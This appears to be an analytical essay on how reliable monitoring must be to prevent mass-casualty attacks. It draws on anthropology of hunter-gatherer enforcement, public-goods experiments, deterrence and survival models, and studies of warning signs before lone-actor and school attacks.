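The anthropologist Christopher Boehm searched published field studies for accounts of how nomadic hunter-gatherers deal with members who bully or cheat. These people typically live in bands of about 30 to 50, without police or a chief who can give orders. Enforcement begins with gossip. Boehm writes that the band in effect keeps a dossier on everybody, and because everybody knows this, most people watch their own behaviour. Someone who misbehaves anyway may get a cool greeting, then open criticism or ridicule. If that doesn't work, the others may refuse to speak to him, expel him, move away without him or, as a last resort, kill him.

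The milder penalties are powerful because a forager depends on the band for food as well as company and has few other bands to join. The anthropologist Jean Briggs experienced one while living with the Utku, an Inuit group. She spoke angrily to visiting sportsmen who wanted to borrow the band's last good canoe. Her hosts found open anger frightening, and for months they stayed polite but hardly visited her tent. They relented after somebody explained that she had been trying to protect them. The band had misjudged her, but it could correct the mistake because the penalty was mild.

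Boehm's survey can't show how often these methods fail, because he looked for cases of groups resisting domination and did not take a careful sample. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) gives a better idea. Wiessner took notes on 308 conversations in 1974 and 1996–97 among the Ju/'hoansi (called the !Kung in older books) of the Kalahari Desert. People criticised somebody in 171 of the conversations and praised somebody in only 22. A lone critic got no visible response 63 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when three or more people joined in. Even group criticism seldom had quick results. In the 124 cases that Wiessner examined for costs and benefits, only 18 offenders visibly reformed or said they would.

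Violence accompanied the criticism in four of the 171 cases. But Wiessner left out conversations in which people were drunk, so the real share was probably higher.

### Killers the group already knew

In *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* (2016), the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 81 disputes among the same people, some from his fieldwork in the 1960s and others from interviews about the past. People drew weapons in 37 of them. Most fights without weapons ended within minutes because people nearby pulled the fighters apart, and the two sides were often joking soon afterwards. According to the website Peaceful Societies, in the fights that Lee and his colleagues saw, women and elders usually stepped in before men could go for their poisoned arrows. They could act before anyone died because a quarrel at a campfire is loud and everybody knew it might turn deadly.

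The Ju/'hoansi were much slower to stop men who had already killed. Lee found 22 killings between 1920 and 1955. A man named /Twi killed at least two people before the community ambushed him in daylight and shot him with so many arrows that he "looked like a porcupine". Men and women then stabbed his body with spears to share the responsibility. (Lee's narrative places three killings before the ambush, but his list of cases has /Twi killing the third victim while under attack.)

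Another man, Gau, speared somebody to death in the 1930s. When his enemies attacked him in revenge, he killed a second man. They attacked again, and he killed a third, while they killed a man and a woman from his group but not Gau himself. A young man finally killed him in a sneak attack in the 1940s, after five other people had died.

Boehm explains that bands hesitate to act against a killer because whoever speaks up may be the next victim, and anyone who kills him may face revenge from his relatives. To avoid revenge, bands often asked one of the killer's own relatives to kill him. Sometimes they did nothing. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who killed repeatedly while the rest of his band treated him with great "respect".

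Secrecy can also defeat informal enforcement in a small group. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, notes that adultery causes many killings among hunter-gatherers, yet bands can't suppress it because the lovers hide it carefully, even from people who gossip constantly. Two plotters could presumably hide their plans from a city, since lovers can hide an affair from the few dozen people who live beside them.

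In 1948 the Tswana, a neighbouring people, appointed a headman at the waterhole of !Kangwa, and the Ju/'hoansi began to bring their serious disputes to his court. Lee thinks the court was popular because they no longer had to settle such disputes under the threat of retaliation. The court did not end the killing at once, since two more homicides took place in the area after the headman's appointment.

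The later history of the Ju/'hoansi offers some evidence about scale. By 1973 as many as 900 of them had settled around a government centre at Tjumǃkui, in what is now Namibia, and by the end of the decade the settlement suffered from violence and drunkenness. Wiessner also reports an enormous rise in homicide between 1993 and 2003, with few consequences for the offenders. Alcohol arrived along with larger, more permanent settlements, so nobody can say how much of the violence was due to size. But people in a permanent settlement can't easily move away from a quarrel, which had been one of the main ways the Ju/'hoansi ended one. Wiessner concludes that the old methods would be "ineffective or insufficient" in a larger, less mobile society.

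### Pastures, fisheries and canals

Informal enforcement has a better record in protecting shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she listed eight principles that lasting arrangements tended to follow. One was that users did the monitoring themselves or employed guards who answered to them. Another was graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or more serious offences.

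On some canals, farmers take water in turns, and the next farmer stands waiting. The waiting farmer has a strong reason to notice if a neighbour takes too long, and can do so with almost no effort. The penalty can start small because someone who broke a rule in a dry year may only need to know that others noticed.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities in 2010 and concluded that the evidence supported Ostrom's principles well. But the communities differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from monitoring. *Mutual Monitoring in Teams* (Carpenter, Bowles and Gintis, 2006) also cites Ostrom's work as evidence that mutual monitoring works, and stresses that the monitors share in what the group produces.

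Ostrom proposed handling large groups by building large systems out of small ones. Farmers on one branch of a canal watch each other, and the branches answer to a wider federation. This can keep enforcement among people who know each other even when thousands share the water. But it only covers people who belong to one of the small groups, and somebody planning a mass killing doesn't have to belong to one the way a farmer who needs water does.

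### Carpenter's experiment with larger groups

In *Punishing free-riders* (2006), Jeffrey Carpenter tested the effect of group size directly. He put 735 students into groups of five or ten to play a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 experimental francs, worth about 67 cents, and decided how many to put into a common account. In one version, each franc in the account paid every group member 0.375 francs. A player who contributed a franc lost 0.625 francs, while the group as a whole received 1.875 francs if it had five members and 3.75 if it had ten. In the other version, each franc paid every member 0.75 francs, so contributing cost less and helped the others more.

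Players could then pay to punish each other. Each penalty point took 10 per cent off the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 franc, and ten points cost 30 francs. A computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so players had little to gain personally from reforming someone they might not meet again.

Monitoring everyone is harder in a large group. To simulate this, Carpenter varied how many of the other players each player could monitor and punish: all, half, one, or none.

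The groups of ten did at least as well as the groups of five. When players could punish all or half of the others, the groups of five roughly kept up their initial contributions, while the groups of ten raised theirs to almost 100 per cent by the end. When each player could punish only one other person, contributions were about as low as with no punishment. Carpenter's statistical model combined all the groups. Compared with no monitoring, it estimated that full monitoring raised contributions by about 4.2 francs and monitoring half of the group raised them by 2.7 francs, while monitoring one person lowered them by 2. The same limits applied to monitoring and punishing, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

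Individual players punished less in the larger groups. After adjusting for how much free riding they faced, players in groups of ten spent about 2.5 francs less per round on punishment than those in groups of five, a large difference given the average of 2.81. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, where people are less likely to help when others could. Carpenter concludes that having more potential punishers outweighed this effect.

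Free riders also responded less to punishment when only one person could punish them. Carpenter suggests that people comply with a norm the group shares but resist a single critic. Lone critics in the camps Wiessner studied met the same resistance.

Carpenter and colleagues offer a model of why large teams can work. Suppose a worker who shirks saves a dollar's worth of effort but costs the team *q* dollars of output, which its *n* members would have shared equally. The worker's gain from shirking is then 1 − *q*/*n*. If *q* is 2, the gain is 50 cents in a team of four and 98 cents in a team of a hundred. As the team grows, the gain never reaches a dollar, but the number of people who might punish the shirker keeps rising. Only enough of them, not all, need to be willing to punish. In their experiment, players punished shirkers even when this cost more than the group gained from it.

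These results are weak evidence about violence. The temptation to shirk is worth less than a dollar in the model, but someone who wants to kill may want it more than anything else. The computer recorded each contribution exactly, and everyone knew what a low one meant, whereas a plotter's acquaintance sees only hints. Gau's enemies risked their lives, while Carpenter's players risked a few cents by punishing a free rider.

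Success in the game also depends on a group's average contribution, so a group does extremely well if 99 of its 100 members contribute everything. Preventing the release of a deadly germ requires all 100 to refrain. Experiments with groups of ten are also weak evidence about cities. Carpenter cites earlier experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and others in which contributions held up in groups of up to 100, but those players could not punish one another.

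### How many people know the plotter

Carpenter's results suggest that the size of a group may matter less than how many people monitor each member. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a plotter's acquaintances has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* acquaintances fail to do so is 0.95 to the power *n*. A plotter with 50 acquaintances would therefore go unreported about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for a plotter with five.

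In this calculation, a plotter with 50 acquaintances is as likely to be noticed in a city of ten million as in a village, so isolation affects a plotter's chances more than population does. A larger population would still contain more plotters. If one person in a million were plotting, a country of 100 million would have 100 plotters. About eight would escape notice if each had 50 acquaintances, and about 77 if each had five.

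The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a careful plotter hides the same things from everybody. Suppose half of all plots leave nothing for acquaintances to see, and in the other half each acquaintance has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and reporting. The average chance that an acquaintance reports a plot is still 5 per cent, but at least half of all plots now go unreported, however many acquaintances each plotter has.

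The bystander effect also makes people's decisions depend on one another. In an extreme case, each person's chance of reporting might fall in proportion to the number of people who could report, from 5 per cent among five acquaintances to 0.5 per cent among 50. The extra acquaintances would then not make a report more likely.

People may also need to talk to each other before they suspect anything. One strange delivery means little to a neighbour who knows nothing else. In the last row of the table, a plot is discovered only if at least two people notice something and tell each other.

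| Assumption | Escapes notice with 5 acquaintances | Escapes notice with 50 acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Each acquaintance independently has a 5 per cent chance | 77% | 8% |
| Half of all plots show nothing; in the rest, each acquaintance has a 10 per cent chance | 80% | 50% |
| Each acquaintance's chance falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent as their number rises from 5 to 50 | 77% | 78% |
| At least two acquaintances must notice something, with a 5 per cent chance each, and compare notes | 98% | 28% |

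The third row is probably too pessimistic, since Carpenter's larger groups did well despite the bystander effect. The last row may best explain the advantage of a small community. Members of a band all know each other and talk round the fire every evening, so if two of them have each noticed something small, they soon put it together. In a city, a plotter's cousin, landlord and workmate may never speak to one another, even if Brin's cameras let each of them see more.

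Loyalty can also discourage people from reporting a plotter. Those who know the plotter best have the best chance of noticing a change but the most to lose by reporting it. When groups of Ju/'hoansi criticised someone, everyone present joined the criticism in only 43 of 128 cases. Wiessner found that others held back for several reasons, including loyalty to relatives and a wish to leave the offender enough support to stay in the camp. Reporting a cousin to the police is a much bigger step than joining in criticism, though friends and relatives have reported some real plotters.

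A plotter can also choose to be isolated. In the past, a plotter who needed an expert's help had to find one and risk arousing suspicion. AI could remove some of that risk by answering questions the plotter would otherwise have to ask a person.

### Norms against striking first

The forum post *Consequences of increased ability to kill* argues that norms could keep the peace even if everybody had the power to kill millions. The poster expects technology to give individuals that power eventually and doubts that anybody could keep it secret. The poster can think of only two stable outcomes: either everyone dies, or everyone with such power takes great care never to use force first, so that no conflict escalates. Game theorists call strategies that never attack first "nice". The best known is tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

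The poster suggests finding out which norms let people get along in societies where anyone can kill anyone else at any moment. The poster admits to being suspicious of a conclusion so close to views they already held. Some hunter-gatherers live in roughly this situation. Boehm cites the anthropologist James Woodburn's observation that a Hadza man in Tanzania can use his hunting weapons to kill anyone he fears, by ambush or while the person sleeps, which gives a would-be bully good reason for restraint.

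Ju/'hoan men had poisoned arrows, and a person hit by one had only an even chance of surviving despite prompt treatment. They still lived in relative harmony most of the time, but feuds accounted for 15 of the 22 killings in Lee's records because one death led to another. Tit for tat can also lead to repeated retaliation once somebody strikes. The poster wonders whether a more forgiving version would do better.

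The Ju/'hoansi had a way to stop a feud. In one case, the day after a man died in a fight, an ally of the dead man's son walked into the killer's camp and killed an older man whom people blamed for starting the fight. By general agreement, the older man's supporters did not resist, and the feud ended. If each act of revenge killed a million people, there might be nobody left to make such an agreement.

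A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter someone who wants as many deaths as possible and does not mind dying. The poster replied that such people are rare, and that society might be able to find out what makes them want this and prevent it. The reader agreed that this was worth trying, because fewer such people would mean less chance that one of them had the skill to make a powerful weapon. That seems right as long as making the weapon takes rare skill. If almost anyone could make it, Bostrom's calculation suggests that having fewer such people would reduce the risk only slightly.

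Another reader expected a society in real danger to go well beyond norms. It might require regular brain scans of everyone with access to dangerous technology, alter the minds of those who looked like a threat, and impose the same system on its neighbours by force. Nobody can do this yet, but it would be even more intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tag. Trying to avoid surveillance by making people trustworthy could lead to the same scans if someone had to check that it had worked.

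### Learning from offences the group survives

A community usually learns that someone is dangerous by living through the harm they cause. The Ju/'hoansi knew that /Twi was dangerous because he had already killed. Ostrom's graduated sanctions start with a light penalty because a farmer who steals a little water can do only a little damage before the next offence. Carpenter's players had ten rounds to punish free riders and see them change. In each case, the others could still act on what they learned from the first offence.

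A person who can kill millions may commit only one serious offence. Gossip could still help prevent it if that person had done smaller things beforehand, such as threatening a colleague or stealing from a laboratory, and the community took these seriously. But many people make threats or steal without planning a massacre, and a patient attacker could avoid doing either.

People might also be able to recognise the preparations for an attack, as the women and elders did when a quarrel grew heated. They had seen enough fights to know when a man was about to reach for his arrows. Hardly anyone has seen a neighbour prepare to kill a million people, so most people would not know what to look for.

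## How reliable monitoring must be when some people cannot be deterred

If no smaller offence gives a warning, fear of punishment has to prevent the first attack. In *Deterring Emergent Technologies* (2016), the retired US Air Force colonels Geis and Hailes treat deterrence as a calculation the attacker makes. The attacker multiplies the value of success by its probability, multiplies the loss from failure by its probability, and holds back only if the expected loss is larger.

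Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker values success at 100, counts prison as a loss of 1,000 and gives the plan an even chance. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 500, so the attacker does not go ahead. Someone who does not mind prison or death might still regret the wasted effort, a loss of perhaps 10. The expected loss is then 5, and this person would go ahead unless the chance of success fell below about 9 per cent. Safeguards would deter such a person only if they defeated more than nine attempts in ten and the person knew it.

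### Where deterrence fails

The threat of punishment is a weak deterrent if the police can't trace an attack to the attacker. In *Invisible Threats*, the legal scholar Gabriella Blum imagines a killer on holiday in Provence who sends a spider-sized drone into a business rival's shower. The drone poisons the rival and destroys itself, leaving nothing for the police to find. Blum expects people to become less inhibited about violence as the risk of detection falls. She is writing about future weapons and deliberately says little about defences. Diseases already present a similar problem, because one with a long incubation period can spread widely before anybody looks for its source.

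Investigators may also blame the wrong person. Geis and Hailes ran exercises in which players had enough information to identify who was behind a series of hostile acts against the United States and its allies. Most of the players still named the wrong culprit.

Even when the police can identify an attacker, a penalty deters only if it threatens something the attacker values. Geis and Hailes list lives, families, groups and salvation as possibilities. A militia that hopes to govern a province has much to lose, but a person who wants to kill everyone has already accepted the loss of everything on the list except perhaps salvation. Someone who believes the world would be better without people might weigh the consequences carefully and still attack. Shame would also have little effect, because such a person would expect to be right.

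Geis and Hailes asked people who had studied the technologies and military strategy to rate different kinds of attacker. The respondents judged individuals harder to deter and to trace than groups or states, but thought groups the most likely to carry out a catastrophic attack with biotechnology. These opinions date from 2016, and AI may since have narrowed the gap between what a group and an individual can do.

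The threat of punishment can make laboratory staff more careful, but it can't prevent every accident, because nobody chooses to have one. Sotos points to an influenza pandemic, circulating in early 1978, that came from a virus preserved in a laboratory.

### Harms larger than any penalty

If the authorities catch only one offender in ten, a standard rule in economics sets the fine at ten times the harm, so that the expected fine equals the damage. Nobody could pay such a fine for a million deaths. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that liability beyond what people own has no further effect on their behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

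Prison has a ceiling too. A murderer who already faces life imprisonment for one victim risks little more by killing a million.

The law can partly solve this problem by punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that benefits someone by 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only the harm, it deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 cancels the benefit of 50. If the law always fines the act itself, it can deter anyone with at least 50 to lose.

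Monitoring lets an inspector fine a laboratory for a faulty seal before any germ escapes. This could do a lot to reduce accidents at companies and universities, which have money and reputations to protect, but it would have little effect on a person with nothing to lose. Shavell argues that when penalties are too weak or offenders too hard to catch, it may be better to prevent the act directly, as a water company does when it fences in a reservoir instead of trying to catch polluters.

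### When one success is enough

When no penalty can deter some people, safety depends mainly on how many of their attempts succeed. Sotos built a simple model to estimate how long civilizations on Earth or other planets might last. Let *E* be the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The model assumes that they act independently, that *E* and *P* stay constant, and that the first attack ends civilization.

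One such person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. All *E* of them refrain for a year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and for *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median survival time is the value of *y* that makes this last probability one half. When *P* is small, it is about 0.7/(*EP*), where 0.7 approximates the natural logarithm of 2.

Sotos's formula does not include monitoring, but a miss rate is easy to add. If monitoring misses a share *m* of attempts, each person's yearly chance of succeeding falls from *P* to *Pm*, and the median becomes about 0.7/(*EPm*). If a million people could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in any year, there would be one attempt every ten years on average.

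| Share of attempts stopped | Median survival | Chance of collapse within 10 years | Chance of collapse within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 70 years | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 700 years | 1% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 7,000 years | 0.1% | 1% |

Each extra nine in the first column makes civilization last ten times as long. Going from 90 to 99 per cent, for example, means stopping nine of every ten attempts that used to get through. Even a median survival time of 700 years leaves about a one-in-ten chance of collapse in each century.

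The table is also based on a constant number of capable people. If that number grew by 2 per cent a year, the median of 700 years would fall to about 135, according to Sotos's formula for growth. The monitors would have to reduce their miss rate by about 2 per cent every year just to keep the yearly risk constant.

Real people also differ in how likely they are to attack. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, shows that individual chances can be added up when they are small. He imagines that making a civilization-ending germ costs $1 billion, which 2,755 people and families could afford. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it, the median time until someone did would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15 per cent chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years.

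In that example, nearly all the danger comes from one person, so monitoring has to work on that person. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts, whoever makes them, and someone equally determined replaces anyone who is caught, the median time until a catastrophe is about 450 years. If the determined person is careful enough to evade the monitors half the time, the median falls to nine years, even though monitoring still stops 99 per cent of everyone else's attempts. Testing a system on ordinary offenders could therefore make it look far safer than it is.

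### Why Bostrom's estimate looks so different

In Sotos's model, halving the number of capable people doubles the median survival time, but Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers cuts the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The results differ because the uncertainty in each model is different. Sotos assumes that any single attack would end civilization, and the uncertainty is about when someone will launch one. Bostrom assumes that willing people will attack once they can, and the uncertainty is about how many successful attacks it would take to devastate civilization.

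Bostrom suggests that if a new weapon let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. The next table applies these figures to 8,000 attackers, one for every million people in the world, who each try once.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed for devastation | None stopped (8,000 succeed) | 90% stopped (800 succeed) | 99% stopped (80 succeed) | 99.9% stopped (8 succeed) |
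|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | Devastated | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 10 million | 120 | Devastated | Devastated | Survives | Survives |
| 100 million | 12 | Devastated | Devastated | Devastated | Survives |
| 1 billion | 2 | Devastated | Devastated | Devastated | Devastated |
| Everyone | 1 | Devastated | Devastated | Devastated | Devastated |

Stopping half of the attackers would not change any result, because the 4,000 who succeeded would still be enough to destroy civilization in every row. Stopping 99 per cent would save civilization in two of the five cases, although this counts civilization as surviving even after 80 attackers have each killed ten million people. Stopping 99.9 per cent would still not be enough for the most powerful weapons.

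The models agree better if we use Sotos's to calculate the chance of collapse within a fixed period. With a million capable people and no monitoring, the chance of collapse within a century is more than 99.9 per cent. Halving the number of capable people lowers it only to about 99.3 per cent, because half a million are still far more than enough to make collapse very likely. But if monitoring stops 99 per cent of attempts, the same halving cuts the chance from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

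The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. This would achieve little on its own against thousands of well-armed attackers, but it could be quite valuable once other safeguards had made a successful attack rare.

### The innocent people a monitor would flag

A monitor can miss fewer dangerous people by reacting to weaker signs, but it will then flag a larger share of harmless people, which is its false alarm rate. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous, and that a system detects 99 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It finds 7,920 dangerous people and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million harmless people, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous person it finds.

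The system wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent people, but because there are a million harmless people for every dangerous one, about 99.9 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. To flag only one innocent person per real threat, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in a million.

Whether a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is tolerable depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If clearing each person took an investigator one working day, 36,000 investigators could handle 8 million cases in a year. A country that employs hundreds of thousands of police officers could handle its share of these cases, and most of the people flagged might only have to answer a few questions. The same ratio would be intolerable if the police arrested everyone flagged before investigating.

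How often the system checks people also matters. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per day, rather than per year, would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once a year if the errors fell at random. Bostrom's freedom tag would analyse everybody continuously, so it would need an extremely low false alarm rate for each hour of video.

A second check on the people flagged could help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 dangerous ones flagged. The number of missed attackers would double to about 160, because the second check would wrongly clear some of the dangerous people the first had flagged. The bigger problem is that the two checks may not make their mistakes independently. A virologist who is flagged by the first check for legal work will probably be flagged by the second as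 well, unless the second uses a different kind of evidence, such as a visit to the laboratory.

Access limits reduce the number of false alarms because fewer people need watching. If only the roughly 180,000 people who have published several papers on genetic techniques could make a weapon, a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate would produce 180 alarms instead of 8 million. Investigators could look into all 180 thoroughly. If AI gave everyone the same skills, monitors would have to watch all 8 billion people again.

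### Multiplying safeguards

If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose 1,000 people set out to cause a catastrophe. Access limits stop 90 per cent of them, monitoring stops 90 per cent of the rest, and physical defences defeat 90 per cent of the attacks that still take place. One attack succeeds, since 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Together the three safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, although none is especially good on its own.

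A government that dropped the access limits would have ten successful attacks instead of one, unless monitoring improved from stopping 90 per cent of attempts to stopping 99 per cent. The improvement required may be even larger, because access limits also make monitoring easier. Someone who has to forge a licence, steal a material or persuade a colleague to help gives monitors more to notice. If monitoring stopped only 80 per cent of attempts once these steps were unnecessary, 20 attacks would succeed.

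The multiplication also underestimates the number of successful attacks if the same weakness defeats every safeguard. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attackers are trusted experts who already have access, know what the monitors look for, and can choose an attack that the defences will not stop. All 10 succeed, and about one of the other 990 gets past all the safeguards. The total is about 11 successful attacks instead of one, although each safeguard still stops about 90 per cent of attackers overall.

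The 2001 anthrax letters show that this worry is realistic. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the attacker had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the expertise to produce very pure spores. Keeping amateurs away from such equipment does not stop someone who has access to it through their job.

Software could create a similar weakness. If one AI model were used to screen DNA orders, monitor laboratories and detect early signs of an outbreak, a trick that fooled it in one of these tasks might work in all three. Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they depend on different people, machines and kinds of evidence. An air filter, for example, would be unaffected by a trick that fools a monitor.

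### How many people would try

All these calculations depend on how many people have both the wish and the ability to kill on a vast scale, and nobody has measured that number. The historical record is fairly reassuring. The anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others, and no biological attack by an individual or small group is known to have killed more.

One explanation is that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, an argument that *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is willing. If 180,000 people have the skill, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.18, so there would probably be nobody.

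Skill and motive may be related. Years of training among colleagues might weed out some disturbed people, which would make the overlap even smaller. But someone who wants to cause mass death can deliberately learn the skill. Sotos points out that a capable person who is certain to attack would reduce the survival time in his model to zero, however peaceful everyone else was.

Sotos's figures can also be roughly checked against history. He counted 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If they could all end civilization and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, he calculates a median survival time for civilization of 3.8 years. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving the roughly eleven years since the end of 2015 would have been only about 14 per cent. The assumed risk is therefore probably too high, most likely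 because few of these people could really make a weapon capable of ending civilization. Sotos calls the exercise speculative.

Civilization's survival is hard to use as evidence that few people are both able and willing to destroy it, because nobody would be here to assess the evidence if civilization had ended. But if there were many such people, there should also have been many failed or smaller attacks, and these have been rare.

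AI could change these figures by giving more people the skill to make a weapon. If 100 million people could make one and one in a million of them were willing to use it, the expected number of people both able and willing would rise from 0.18 to 100, without anyone becoming more violent. The laboratory trial in Boston found no clear sign that AI spreads this skill, but it used models from mid-2025.

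A researcher who works on detecting engineered pandemics sees another reason to distrust the record of past attacks, because easier access to the means of mass harm changes who tries to cause it. Terrorists have mostly used violence for political ends, which killing everyone would defeat. A few other people believe the planet, or its animals, would be better off without humans. They have no reason to carry out a small attack, such as mailing anthrax to a senator, because a few deaths would add to the suffering without bringing their goal nearer. They would therefore be missing from the history of terrorism even if they existed in some numbers, and might act for the first time once a single person could kill everyone. The researcher expects some of them to be capable and careful enough to work in secret for years.

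This is a good argument against treating past attackers as a fair sample of future ones. It doesn't show how many such people there are, and holding a bleak opinion of humanity is very different from spending years preparing to act on it. But anyone who did prepare for years would be among the people a monitor is most likely to miss.

How reliable monitoring must be therefore depends greatly on how many attempts there are. With one attempt every ten years, stopping 99 per cent of attempts gives a median survival time of 700 years. If everyone on Earth had a weapon that could end civilization, and one person in a million tried to use it each year, there would be 8,000 attempts a year. To give the same median survival time, monitoring could then miss no more than one attempt in eight million.

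## What monitoring has caught and missed so far

Nobody knows how often monitoring would miss an attempt to kill millions, because hardly anyone has tried. The evidence comes from smaller crimes, such as school shootings, terrorist bombings and the deliberate crash of an airliner. In many of them, somebody had noticed something wrong beforehand.

### Friends and relatives usually knew something

Lone attackers have no accomplices who might expose them, but many reveal their plans themselves. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examines 119 people who carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or in isolated pairs. In 79 per cent of cases other people knew about the person's extremist ideology, and in 58 per cent someone else knew details of the preparations. The attacks were rarely sudden, so there was often time to intervene.

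Other researchers counted different things. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues searched British police files for bystanders who saw some of the preparations without knowing the plan or sympathising with it. An example is someone who saw a colleague looking at bomb-making manuals at work. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) counted attackers who had revealed extreme views or an intention to act. The FBI searched investigation files on American shooters for any behaviour that had made someone more than slightly uneasy.

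| Study | Cases and evidence | Main figure | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, 2014 | 119 lone terrorists, mostly from public sources | Family or friends knew of the intention in 64% | Plotters who never became public |
| Gill and colleagues, police files | 49 lone terrorists in the UK, 1995–2015 | A bystander saw preparations in 63% | Plotters the police never identified |
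| RUSI | 120 lone terrorists in Europe, 2000–2014, from public sources | 46% revealed their views or intentions | Plots that the plotter abandoned or the police stopped quietly |
| FBI | 63 shooters in the US, 2000–2013, from investigation files | Somebody noticed worrying behaviour in 100% | Everyone whom somebody stopped before the shooting |

The FBI's figure of 100 per cent includes behaviour, such as quarrelling with a supervisor, that seems ominous only after a shooting. Only 56 per cent had told someone they intended to harm people. In all four studies, a substantial minority of attackers, and sometimes a majority, revealed nothing that specific.

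These samples also leave out harmless people who behave in the same way. To help fill this gap, *The Base Rate Study* compared lone terrorists with 2,108 members of the public. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job. But millions of peaceful people have at least one of these traits, so the traits would be nearly useless for picking out an attacker.

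### Much of what they knew went no further

In 83 per cent of the FBI's cases, someone who had noticed a problem spoke to the future shooter. Someone told the police in 41 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent at least one person who had noticed did nothing. These figures overlap because several people usually noticed each shooter. The FBI points out that relatives and friends are best placed to notice, but that loyalty, disbelief or fear of the consequences may keep them from acting.

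These figures can't show how often a report prevents a shooting, because everyone in the sample went on to shoot. In 26 cases the police had heard something worrying beforehand, although the information may have been too vague to act on.

*Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) comes closer to measuring success, because its figures include plotters whom the police caught in time. When lone terrorists had revealed something, nothing further happened in 37.8 per cent of cases, and the person they told helped them in another 9.5 per cent. A report led to an arrest that prevented the attack in 17.6 per cent. In 13.6 per cent, the police knew but took no further action or failed to prevent the attack. Gill doesn't state the number of cases, but the percentages fit a total of 74. If so, and leaving aside two sting operations, the police knew about 23 plotters beforehand and stopped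 13 of them.

More reports would probably have helped but would not have been enough. Many would also have come late, since about a third of these disclosures happened within a week of the attack.

The US Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 school attacks carried out between 1974 and 2000. In 81 per cent of them, at least one person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. A 2021 Secret Service study of 67 school plots stopped between 2006 and 2018 found that, again, it was mostly the plotters' friends and classmates who had seen or heard about the plan. Because other children often knew in both sets of cases, the outcome seems to have depended on whether one of them told an adult who acted.

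The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years. Some of the 67 plots might also have ended without any intervention, since a teenager can talk about an attack for months and never carry it out. Schools also suit mutual monitoring unusually well, because students see one another every day, know who is behaving strangely, and can report to a teacher instead of the police.

Adults find it harder to report someone they know. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes an Australian study of people who had to decide whether to do so. They felt guilt and shame, and feared losing their place in the community, even when they thought reporting was right. Many were also unsure whom to tell. Some who tried the local police were passed from one agency to another, a problem the researchers called "the leaky pipeline".

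A report can reach the right agency and still not prevent an attack. The young man who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to government programmes for preventing extremism, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*. An official review in 2025 concluded that staff had closed his case too early, partly because he had no clear ideology. They were looking for recruits to a cause, and he was mainly interested in violence. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might include people with equally odd motives, and a programme built around known ideologies would tend to dismiss them too.

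### What mass data collection added

A state could avoid depending on friends and relatives by collecting information on everyone. The best-documented test of this is the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, which covered the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all calls but not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent US government body with access to classified files, examined what the programme had achieved.

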